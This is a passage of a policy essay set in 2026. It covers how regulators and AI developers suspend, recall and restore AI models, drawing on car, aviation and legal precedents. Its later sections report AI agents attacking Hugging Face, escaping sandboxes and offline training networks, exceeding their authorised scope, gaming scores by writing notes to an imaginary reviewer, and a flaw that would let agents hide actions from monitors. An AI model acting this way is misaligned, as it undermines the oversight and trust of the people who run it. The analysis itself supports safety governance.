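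The AI Kill Switch Act mentions returning customers to an earlier version as an option. This works only if the earlier version lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing previous versions too when nobody knows whether going back would help. The developer also has to keep the old version ready to run, and customers' software has to work with that version. An order that halts releases should make clear that restoring an old version does not count as a new release. Otherwise, a developer might have to leave the faulty version running.

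### Cruise's permits and Tesla's update

Regulators can treat self-driving systems already on the road in very different ways. In late 2023, California stopped Cruise's driverless taxis altogether, but federal regulators let about two million Teslas keep driving while the company changed their software.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had first tried limiting the number of driverless cars Cruise could operate. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the department asked the company to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, while it investigated. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

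On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, with immediate effect and no end date. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise disputed officials' complaint that it had not at first shown them footage of the dragging. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

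The department let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver behind the wheel. In the terms of O'Brien and colleagues, it removed the system's autonomy and left the rest in place. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. Repairing the software alone did not restore the permits, because the department also had to be able to trust what Cruise told it.

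In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall nearly every car it had sold in the United States because of Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot system that keeps a car in its lane. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, had investigated crashes for more than two years and concluded that Autosteer did too little to make drivers pay attention. Tesla disputed the regulator's analysis. In American car law a "recall" usually means a free repair, and here Tesla sent an update over the internet that added more warnings and checks. Owners could keep driving and using Autosteer.

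Stopping Cruise's few hundred cars inconvenienced passengers, who could take another taxi. Ordering two million Tesla drivers off the road would have been absurd, though the regulator might have asked Tesla to disable Autosteer until the update was ready. Teslas also had human drivers, and the fault was that the cars monitored them poorly, so more monitoring was a plausible remedy.

The update may not have been enough. In April 2024 the regulator opened a review because updated cars were still crashing. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. If a regulator leaves a suspect system in use because a patch exists, it needs to test the patch and check that people can't turn it off.

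### One developer under three orders

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model, version 1. Its engineers have prepared a patch that makes version 1 resist a newly published jailbreak. They have also finished a more capable model, version 2, which the company's programmers already use but which is still awaiting release. Another firm uses version 1 in a tool that summarises patients' records for hospitals.

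The table compares halting all the developer's new releases without exemptions, recalling only version 1, and shutting down every model the developer runs.

| | Release halt | Recall of version 1 | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, in use | Stays in use, with the jailbreak still working | Users lose it | Stops |
| Safety patch for version 1 | The developer cannot deliver it | Reaches nobody until version 1 returns, but may help to justify its return | The developer can neither deliver it nor test it |
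| Version 2, awaiting release | Waits | Can go on sale | Waits |
| Version 2, used internally | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Hospital tool built on version 1 | Works, but without the patch | Stops unless its maker can switch models | Stops, and the maker has to find another developer's model |

The release halt protects the public from version 2 but leaves everyone using a model with a known weakness, even though a fix is ready. It also has no effect on the company's own programmers. If version 2 tended to break out of its test environment, they would be the most likely to trigger this behavior.

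The recall gives the developer a strong reason to launch version 2 quickly, because its customers need a replacement. If both versions share the fault, the recall will have moved those customers to a more capable model with the same problem. An authority that recalls version 1 should ask whether version 2 had the same training before it lets the developer offer it as a substitute.

A full shutdown deals with a fault wherever it is, including an internal one, but it also stops engineers from running the model to find out what went wrong. A shutdown order should let them, or independent investigators, run a copy on computers with no outside connection.

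None of the three orders suits this company very well. If the only known problem is the jailbreak, the authority could let version 1 stay in use with the patch and check whether version 2 resists the same attack. If it suspects a fault in the training of both versions, it could leave version 1 available for ordinary questions, cut off its access to tools, hold back version 2, and restrict the programmers to an isolated copy. The authority would need the power to limit use as well as halt releases, and few current laws provide both.

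### Letting safety patches through

If a release halt exempts safety patches, officials have to decide when to check that a patch is what the developer claims. If they check before the patch is released, attackers can keep using the jailbreak it is meant to fix in the meantime.

A developer should be able to install an urgent patch immediately and send the authority its test results and a copy of the previous version within a day. Testers could then give both versions the same dangerous tasks. If the patched version did better at any of them, the developer would have to reverse the change. Because the authority would hold both versions, it could easily catch a developer that used the exemption to release a new product.

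Patches can also cause harm. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked more harmless requests during programming, and a similar filter might stop a hospital tool from answering a legitimate question about a poisonous dose. Product makers should have a quick way to report such failures and time to test patches that aren't urgent. But a customer shouldn't be able to refuse an essential fix indefinitely, or the developer would face the problem that arose with Tesla's optional settings.

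### Hospitals and infrastructure

Some users can't safely stop using an AI system at an hour's notice. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries a sudden shutdown may kill people or do great economic damage. Perez makes a similar point with an escalator, where anyone may press the stop button but an unnecessary stop can injure riders. He treats industrial plants as a harder case because their operators have to shut them down in a set sequence of steps.

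In the scenario about agents and destabilisation, the company exempts a pre-approved list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy firms that use the model for narrow tasks. It contacts other safety-critical customers to help them switch systems. Such a list has to exist before the emergency, whereas Lutnick's list of approved Mythos 5 users came only after they had spent two weeks without the model.

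An authority that halts an AI model already in use should exempt hospitals only when the suspected fault does not affect their work. If criminals are using a jailbreak to plan cyberattacks, a hospital that uses the model to summarise records poses no danger and should keep its access. But if the model sometimes invents patients' allergies, it is especially dangerous in hospitals, and exempting them all automatically would leave it running there.

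Hospitals need a fallback for faults that require switching off an AI system already in use. This could be another developer's model, a simpler program or staff who still know how to do the work by hand. Trained staff are the most reliable fallback, since a suspension may cover several developers whose models share a fault. But their skills are also the easiest to lose, because people stop practising tasks that software does for them. A hospital that relies on AI for urgent work should occasionally rehearse without it, as many already do for computer failures.

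Regulators need to know in advance how much depends on each model. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew which reactors Babcock & Wilcox had designed, and utilities could calculate how closing them would affect the summer's electricity supply. There is no comparable record of which hospitals, banks or water companies rely on a particular AI model. Many of them use the model through another firm's product and may not know they depend on it.

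### Contracts with downstream companies

The maker of the hospital tool has promised hospitals a working product and relies on the developer to deliver it. When an order withdraws version 1, somebody has to bear the loss. American contract law generally excuses a company that can't perform because of a government order, but the details depend on the contract and exactly what the order forbids.

The June order barred only foreign nationals, so an American customer could have argued that no order prevented Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic could reasonably have answered that it could not tell foreign users from American ones, but a well-written contract would have settled the matter in advance.

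A developer that restricts or withdraws a model before the government orders it to can't cite an order to excuse the interruption. If its contracts penalise every interruption, it has a financial reason to wait for an order while a dangerous model keeps running. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers get their customers' agreement to deployment corrections in advance. Such a clause should cover limits on tools and capacity as well as full withdrawal, so that contract terms don't influence which measure the developer chooses.

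Customers who accept a safety clause can fairly ask the developer to give notice when the danger allows it, explain which functions it has restricted, refund fees for the period, and keep an earlier version available for a fixed time. Without such terms, a developer might use the clause to drop a product that had become unprofitable. Smaller customers have little power to negotiate, so regulators might have to set minimum terms for products that hospitals and infrastructure companies use.

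### Models whose weights are public

Almost all of these measures assume that the developer controls access to the model. A developer cannot, for example, cap requests to a copy that runs on someone else's computer. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

A recall of published weights can still reduce their use. The developer can delete its own download page, and respectable businesses will mostly stop using a model that regulators have declared unsafe, if only because of the legal risk. Criminals won't stop, so a recall is far more effective against accidental harm than against deliberate misuse.

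A corrected version may help more than a recall. If a model gives bad medical advice, for example, its developer can publish new weights and urge people to switch. A release halt would forbid this unless the exemption for safety patches covered published weights. The authority has a reason to check the new version first, because it can't reverse the publication if that version has another dangerous ability. Meanwhile, the developer could publish a warning and a separate filter, neither of which requires new weights.

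Public weights can also force restrictions on models that are not public. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, someone leaks the weights of one company's best model. People use it to develop attacks that defeat the filters on a second company's more capable model, and the second company has to consider withdrawing that model. Nobody can control the leaked model, so the corrections have to be made to the second company's model, which its developer still controls.

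O'Brien (2024), in a summary also titled *Deployment corrections*, suggests that policymakers could require frontier developers to keep control over access to their models. That would make every later correction possible, but it would also prohibit publishing the weights of covered models. Defenders who rely on open models, as Hugging Face did in July, would have to use less capable ones. A narrower rule could delay publication until a model had been used for some months through the developer's own servers. During that time, the developer would learn more about the model's faults and could still withdraw it if they were serious.

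## How a suspension is reviewed and lifted

Lifting a suspension safely takes five steps: preserving the evidence, finding the cause, repairing the fault, checking the repair, and returning the system to use in stages. Perez found that current AI laws barely cover this process. Aviation regulators have much more practice with it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months while it established the cause of two crashes and approved a repair. In 2013, the FAA let the Boeing 787 fly again after 100 days, before anyone knew why two of its batteries had failed.

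### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA let the MAX keep flying but told airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual. Pilots were to follow it if the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, moved when it should not. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 more people.

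China stopped MAX flights on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The FAA still maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe, according to The Sentinel-Record's *US, Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* (2019). Canada joined some 40 other countries in barring the aircraft on 13 March, and the FAA followed within hours. The trade publication AIN (2019) reported that the FAA was by then the last authority in the world still allowing the flights.

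The FAA gave its evidence in the order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Wreckage from the second crash had shown how the aircraft was configured just after take-off, and new satellite data gave a more precise picture of its flight path. Together they indicated "some similarities" between the accidents. The FAA said that a shared cause was possible and needed investigation, but did not claim to know the cause. China and the EU had acted before this evidence appeared.

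Investigators traced the fault to MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when it points too steeply into the airflow. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) requires new software that compares two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can now act only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also had to add a warning for when the sensors disagree, and airlines had to reroute some wiring, revise their flight manuals and train pilots in a simulator.

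A technical board reviewed the redesign of MCAS. Its members came from the Air Force, NASA and a federal transport research centre, and included FAA specialists who had not worked on the original approval. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU jointly tested the new procedures with airline pilots of varying experience. The FAA published its proposal in August 2020 and received about 230 public comments. Some commenters, including families of people killed on the Ethiopian flight, questioned whether the aircraft should have MCAS at all. The FAA answered that the aircraft could fly and land safely even with MCAS switched off. The agency changed little in the final version beyond two checklists.

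The FAA lifted the grounding in three parts on 18 and 20 November 2020, according to its *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). Newly built aircraft could fly once they had certificates under the amended design. Foreign aircraft could return to US airspace, but the FAA could still restrict any whose home regulator did not require an equivalent repair. The existing American fleet came last, and each aircraft needed its modifications, a sensor test and a trial flight before carrying passengers.

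Other regulators decided for themselves when the 737 MAX could fly again. The EU's aviation agency proposed its own directive instead of adopting the FAA's, according to EASA (2020). It cleared the aircraft in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume MAX flights until January 2023.

### The Boeing 787

The Boeing 787 was a new design with large lithium-ion batteries. On 7 January 2013, one of these batteries caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the American 787s that day. It required operators to show that the batteries were safe (Los Angeles Times, *FAA regulators ground all Boeing 787 Dreamliners*, 2013).

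The order also stopped Boeing from delivering new 787s, so it worked as both a recall and a halt on releases. On 12 March the FAA approved Boeing's plan for a redesign and testing, and on 19 April it approved the finished design. A new directive took effect on 26 April, and Ethiopian Airlines flew passengers on the 787 again the next day.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013) acknowledges that neither the American nor the Japanese investigators had yet determined the cause of the battery failures. Boeing and the FAA had instead considered every cause they could think of and designed three layers of protection. Better insulation and a gentler charging system made a battery cell less likely to fail. More insulation between the cells made a failure less likely to spread. If the whole battery failed anyway, a sealed steel box would contain the fire and a duct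 would carry the smoke out of the aircraft.

Japan's investigators finished in September 2014 without finding a definite cause, according to AIN (2014). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), two months later, almost 19 months after flights had resumed. The NTSB concluded that a short circuit inside one cell had started the Boston fire and that the heat had spread to the other seven. Boeing's safety analysis had ruled out that sequence.

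In January 2014, a battery cell overheated in a Japan Airlines 787 parked near Tokyo. The redesign had not prevented the failure, but the new box contained the damage and kept it from endangering the aircraft. If the FAA had waited for a complete explanation, it would have kept the 787 grounded for well over a year longer, with little obvious benefit.

### Who could do each step for an AI model

No AI authority has the staff and powers that the FAA and the NTSB had between them, but existing organisations could do much of the work.

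| Step | Who could do it | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | The developer and its cloud providers, with a sealed copy for the authority | The model's weights, filters, instructions and activity logs as they were during the incident |
| Investigate | Independent investigators, helped by the developer's engineers | The logs, training records, staff, and a copy of the model without its filters |
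| Fix | The developer | The findings, including the exact attack or behaviour behind the order |
| Validate | Testers who did not approve the model the first time | The versions from before and after the fix, with and without filters |
| Reopen in stages | The developer, at a pace set by the authority | Usage figures and incident reports from each stage |

Investigators can copy a model and leave the original with the engineers, which makes it easier to preserve than wreckage from an accident. Logs are easier to lose, because developers often delete customers' conversations after a fixed period and an agent may have left traces on several companies' servers. On the first day, the authority should order all of these companies to stop deleting logs. Since the logs may also contain customers' secrets, investigators should be allowed to search only the relevant accounts and periods.

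The investigators should be independent of the regulator, as the NTSB is of the FAA. In its 787 report, the NTSB criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing, which the FAA would have been less likely to do itself. Boeing and the FAA took part in that investigation, according to the record of a U.S. House (2013) hearing, so the NTSB could use their expertise without giving them control of its findings. Federal law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it safer for engineers to speak openly. The closest American equivalent for AI is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, but it would be judging its own department's decision if Commerce ordered another halt.

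Outside researchers could fill some of this gap, but only if developers have to give them access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose which week of its agents' activity METR and Redwood Research would examine. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a halt depends.

The FAA's two approvals of the 787 battery repair are a good model for reviewing an AI developer's repairs. The developer could submit a plan listing its intended changes and tests, and the authority could accept or amend the plan before the work began. The developer would then know what it had to show, and the authority would find it harder to add new demands later.

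CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute could validate the repair together, as the aviation regulators did. They might then let the developer restore access in stages, first to a few known customers, then to the public with a low limit on requests and no access to tools, and finally to everyone without those restrictions. Each stage needs a rule for when to go back. Otherwise, officials who see a new problem will have to decide under pressure whether it is serious enough to justify another halt.

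### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Engineers can usually locate the fault in an aircraft. They could trace the MAX's behaviour to one sensor reading and one piece of software, and the FAA could specify the repair in degrees. The FAA also had written standards to apply, which require an airliner to be able to fly and land safely after any single failure, and after any combination of failures that is not extremely improbable.

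A jailbreak is one of an unknown number of ways to word a request, so blocking it is little evidence that the others will fail. If testers make 1,000 varied attempts to defeat a repaired filter and all of them fail, a standard statistical rule (3 divided by the number of attempts) lets them be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attempts would succeed. If attackers make 100,000 attempts a day, as many as 300 might still work. The calculation applies only to attempts like those the testers made, and a skilled attacker will look for a method nobody has tried.

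An attacker who tries 100 independent variations against a filter that blocks 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Testing therefore cannot prove that a model has no jailbreaks left, and an authority that demanded such proof would never lift the suspension.

Aviation testing can underestimate risks, however. Boeing had estimated that a 787 battery cell would vent smoke or gas about once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, almost 400 times as often. Boeing had based its estimate on industrial batteries with a similar design but a different use. It also relied on a single test in which engineers drove a nail through one cell of an early version of the battery. AI developers can make the same mistake if they test a model on short conversations and then sell it as an agent that works unsupervised for days.

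The 787 is therefore a better precedent for AI than the MAX. The FAA did not require proof that the battery would never fail again, only strong evidence that a failure would do little harm. For a jailbreak, an authority could require three things:

- The reported technique no longer works, and neither do close variations of it.
- Skilled testers, given an agreed number of hours and full access, cannot get significantly more dangerous help from the model than other available models give.
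- The developer can detect misuse and cut off the account responsible before the user completes an attack.

The last condition serves the same purpose as the steel box. It works much better for cyberattacks, which often take many requests, than for instructions for making a pathogen, where a single answer may be enough. It is useless once the weights are public.

Delays matter more for AI models than for aircraft. Airlines still wanted the Boeing 737 MAX after its 20-month grounding, but a frontier model would be obsolete by then, so a suspension that took as long to lift would in practice ban the model permanently.

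### Three ways to end a suspension

A suspension can end on a fixed date, when the developer proves a specified repair, or when the regulator decides that it should.

Section 303 of the US Clean Air Act limits emergency pollution orders to 60 days. The original 1970 version only let the government ask a court to stop dangerous pollution, according to George Washington University's *Part 1*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can now issue orders itself, but it must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm that its information is accurate, according to the text published by GovInfo. If the agency sues before the 60 days run out, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees, as FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 7603* shows.

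The EPA used this power in May 2021 against the Limetree Bay oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands. The refinery had had four serious incidents since February, and many people living nearby said its pollution had made them ill. The order required the company to stop operating, audit its equipment and submit a plan to correct the problems, according to the Justice Department. The government sued on day 59 and filed an agreement with the company that extended the halt, according to the EPA. The time limit meant officials had to take their case to a judge to keep the unsafe refinery closed.

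That worked partly because Limetree agreed to the extension. A developer that wanted to resume could answer questions slowly and wait for the deadline, especially if the authority had few technical staff. Legislators could prevent this by pausing the time limit whenever a developer withholds evidence.

A time limit also does little to constrain officials who can renew the order themselves. A national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president continues it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have continued it for more than 45 years. Officials who want to extend an AI suspension should have to persuade a judge each time.

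Officials give the developer a clear goal when they specify a repair, but they may specify the wrong repair. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's change to the flight manual relied on pilots to recognise and correct a fault that the aircraft still had, and it did not prevent a second crash. An AI authority would repeat that error if it accepted a warning to users as a remedy for an agent that escapes its limits.

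The condition for lifting a suspension must also apply to someone who can meet it. The 787 order applied to airlines, and a commentary in AIN objected that an airline cannot redesign a battery. In 1979, by contrast, the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate, its approval of the design, until the flaw was fixed. An AI order should likewise make the developer responsible for fixing the model, even if the incident involved another company's product.

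Discretion lets officials adapt to what investigators find. The MAX order had no end date and was to last until the FAA's head decided it was no longer necessary. The law limited his discretion somewhat, because the FAA had to begin a proceeding at once and give it priority where practicable. The public could also see and criticise the proposed repair. Without such limits, officials can keep a model offline to avoid blame for a second incident, or use its return to bargain for something else. Anthropic's commitments on future models, made before Fable 5 came back, show how easily such bargaining can happen.

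Limetree's order combined all three methods. It set a time limit, listed the audits and the plan the company had to complete, and let the EPA allow an earlier restart if the agency was satisfied, according to the Justice Department's complaint (2021). An AI law could do the same with shorter periods. An order might last 30 days, and the authority would have to issue written conditions for lifting it within the first week and lift it as soon as the developer met them.

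### Reasons, hearings and review

A regulator has time to give reasons even in an emergency. The FAA issued its MAX order on the day the wreckage evidence emerged. In about two pages, it described both crashes, the new evidence, its legal authority, the test flights it would still allow and how to appeal. An AI authority could publish a similar statement and withhold the details of an attack until the developer had blocked it.

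The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and a hearing first. A developer could argue that a halt before any hearing violates this right. It would have a good point that a hearing first could prevent mistakes, because officials know least at the beginning and the developer may be able to correct them in an hour by running the same test on other models.

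The Supreme Court has allowed regulators to take emergency action before a hearing, but the Constitution requires a prompt hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), it let New York suspend a racehorse trainer without a prior hearing after a horse failed a drug test, but ruled against the state because it did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards.

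How quickly a suspension must be reviewed depends on the case. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a bank official who had been charged with a crime. Ninety days would be far too slow for AI, since the whole Fable 5 halt lasted 18 days. The MAX order gave airlines 60 days to petition an appeals court, but the court had no legal deadline for ruling. Even the 2010 ruling that blocked the first drilling moratorium came more than 18 days after the order. An AI law should therefore set a deadline for the court as well as the company, perhaps requiring a first ruling within a week on whether the halt may continue.

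Judges may struggle to assess the technical evidence within a week, but they could appoint an independent expert. They would only have to check whether officials had identified a plausible danger, tested the obvious alternatives and considered the developer's answer, not whether the model was safe.

Export controls are exempt from the ordinary review of agency decisions, but courts can generally still hear constitutional claims against them. A developer that received no reasons and no hearing could therefore argue that the suspension was unconstitutional.

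### Secret evidence and mistaken orders

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is probably the most useful American precedent on secret evidence. President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond, but did not have to disclose the classified evidence.

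For most AI faults, it makes little sense to keep the evidence secret from the developer. Officials have good reason to hide a working jailbreak from the public, but the developer needs it to fix the fault. Intelligence about who has used a model is different, because disclosing it could expose a source. A judge could examine such evidence privately, or a security-cleared lawyer could challenge it for the developer. The authority should also give the developer a summary detailed enough to answer. If it cannot, it should have to justify the suspension on its other evidence.

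A developer that overturns a suspension in court may already have lost most of its customers, and American law offers it little compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. Federal law also protects the government from most damages claims over officials' policy judgements. A private company that obtains a temporary court order usually has to deposit money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong, but the federal government is exempt.

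Fully compensating developers for mistaken suspensions might make officials too cautious, because one mistaken halt of a leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Without any compensation, officials would face almost no consequences for careless orders. A reasonable compromise is to compensate a developer for its direct losses only if a court finds that officials ignored evidence they had or could easily have obtained. The government would then owe nothing for an order that was sensible when officials made it, even if the danger turned out not to exist.

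### The free-speech objection

A developer could also argue that suspending a model violates the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the Amendment protects computer source code. A model also produces text that people want to read, and readers have their own right to receive information. Stopping a release resembles a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication before it happens. American courts distrust these orders more than almost any other restriction on speech.

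Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as anyone's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. Other judges may disagree, particularly where a developer has deliberately shaped the opinions a model expresses.

The government's better reply is that it is regulating what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did. That reasoning would support suspending an agent that breaks into computers, but not suspending a model because officials disliked its political answers.

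Dangerous knowledge is the difficult case because the information itself causes the harm. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The episode suggests that a court might block instructions for making a pathogen, but that a halt would be hard to defend if other models gave the same instructions.

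Courts could decide many of these disputes on procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a law requiring a censor's approval for each film shown in cinemas, the Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wants to block a film must quickly go to court and prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect it, and may hold it back only briefly in the meantime. If judges applied the same rule to AI, a suspension with a short time limit and an early hearing would have a fair chance of being upheld, but one that lasted "until further notice" and left the developer to bring the case probably would not.

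The First Amendment may also limit informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten companies with enforcement to punish or suppress someone else's speech. A developer that delayed a model at the government's request could make a similar argument if officials had threatened it because of its public views. It would need evidence of the threat and the motive, which is hard to get when officials made the request by phone.

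## Pauses that AI companies impose on themselves

A developer can stop its own work without a statute or a judge, and nobody has to decide whether the halt violates its rights. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work several times in 2026. Governments would have little need for a power to suspend releases if they could rely on companies to stop whenever they found a danger. But most of the 2026 pauses covered internal training and testing, which an emergency suspension would not affect, and only a few held back a release.

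### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI first stopped work after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then checked each job separately before restarting it.

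OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, so it can also learn to cheat. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and to monitor more of them. It said it slowed down because of the attack and because of early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety policy. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

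OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and it gave no date for restarting them.

OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra. On 7 August it said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its policy required. A White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were strong enough for release.

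OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests and decided that the model passed. Its evidence included an experiment based on the Hugging Face attack. Models received very hard hacking tasks and could try to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a regulator would want someone else to repeat the experiment before relying on the result.

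### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

By September OpenAI was training its frontier models in an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages for practising browsing without touching real sites. On 20 September a research model exploited a mistake in the network settings and got out. OpenAI paused frontier training, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause also covered internal use of its frontier models, and that both training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days later.

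OpenAI still used its most dangerous models to test its own security. It used the models that were best at hacking to run teams of agents that looked for weaknesses in its research systems. Some agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said the agents had found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. A shutdown order with no exemption for security testing would have prevented this work, and OpenAI might have restarted training with the same weaknesses.

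Outsiders had difficulty following OpenAI's pause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that the decision came on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In its later statement, OpenAI dated the pause to 20 September and attributed it to the network escape. It had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that only OpenAI could judge. It announced the restart on 23 October.

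On 22 October two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026).

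OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for reliably staying within its scope. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. The restart on 1 October covered training and internal use, so it does not show that the release is going ahead.

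### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's summer pauses followed two disclosures. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after an outside tester mistakenly left an evaluation connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

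Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, and briefly paused its own internal tests. It built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Both kinds of test had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the same date, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

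Anthropic had made quieter changes earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, apparently to earn higher scores. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work.

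Anthropic at first publicly rejected the need for a pause like OpenAI's. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's position that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one. Yet Anthropic's own pause of riskier training environments had almost certainly begun by then. Its confidence in August rested partly on pre-release checks, which it later admitted had not indicated misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

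### The announcement of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. It had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, which would give staff time to improve safety and security. The company would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

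The release pause is the closest either company has come to suspending releases in general, but its boundaries are unclear. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. The report gives no start date for the pause and no condition for ending it. Customers cannot tell whether a more capable update to an existing model would count as new.

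Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), which attributes the difference to pressure from investors who want new models quickly.

| Pause | What continued | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
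|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, announced in August | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Main pause over; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: frontier training and internal use, September | Security tests using its own agents | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Frontier training, after 1 October | Open-ended | Unclear |
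| Anthropic: tests of hacking ability | Use of released models | Brief for internal tests; outside tests resumed by 31 August | Over |
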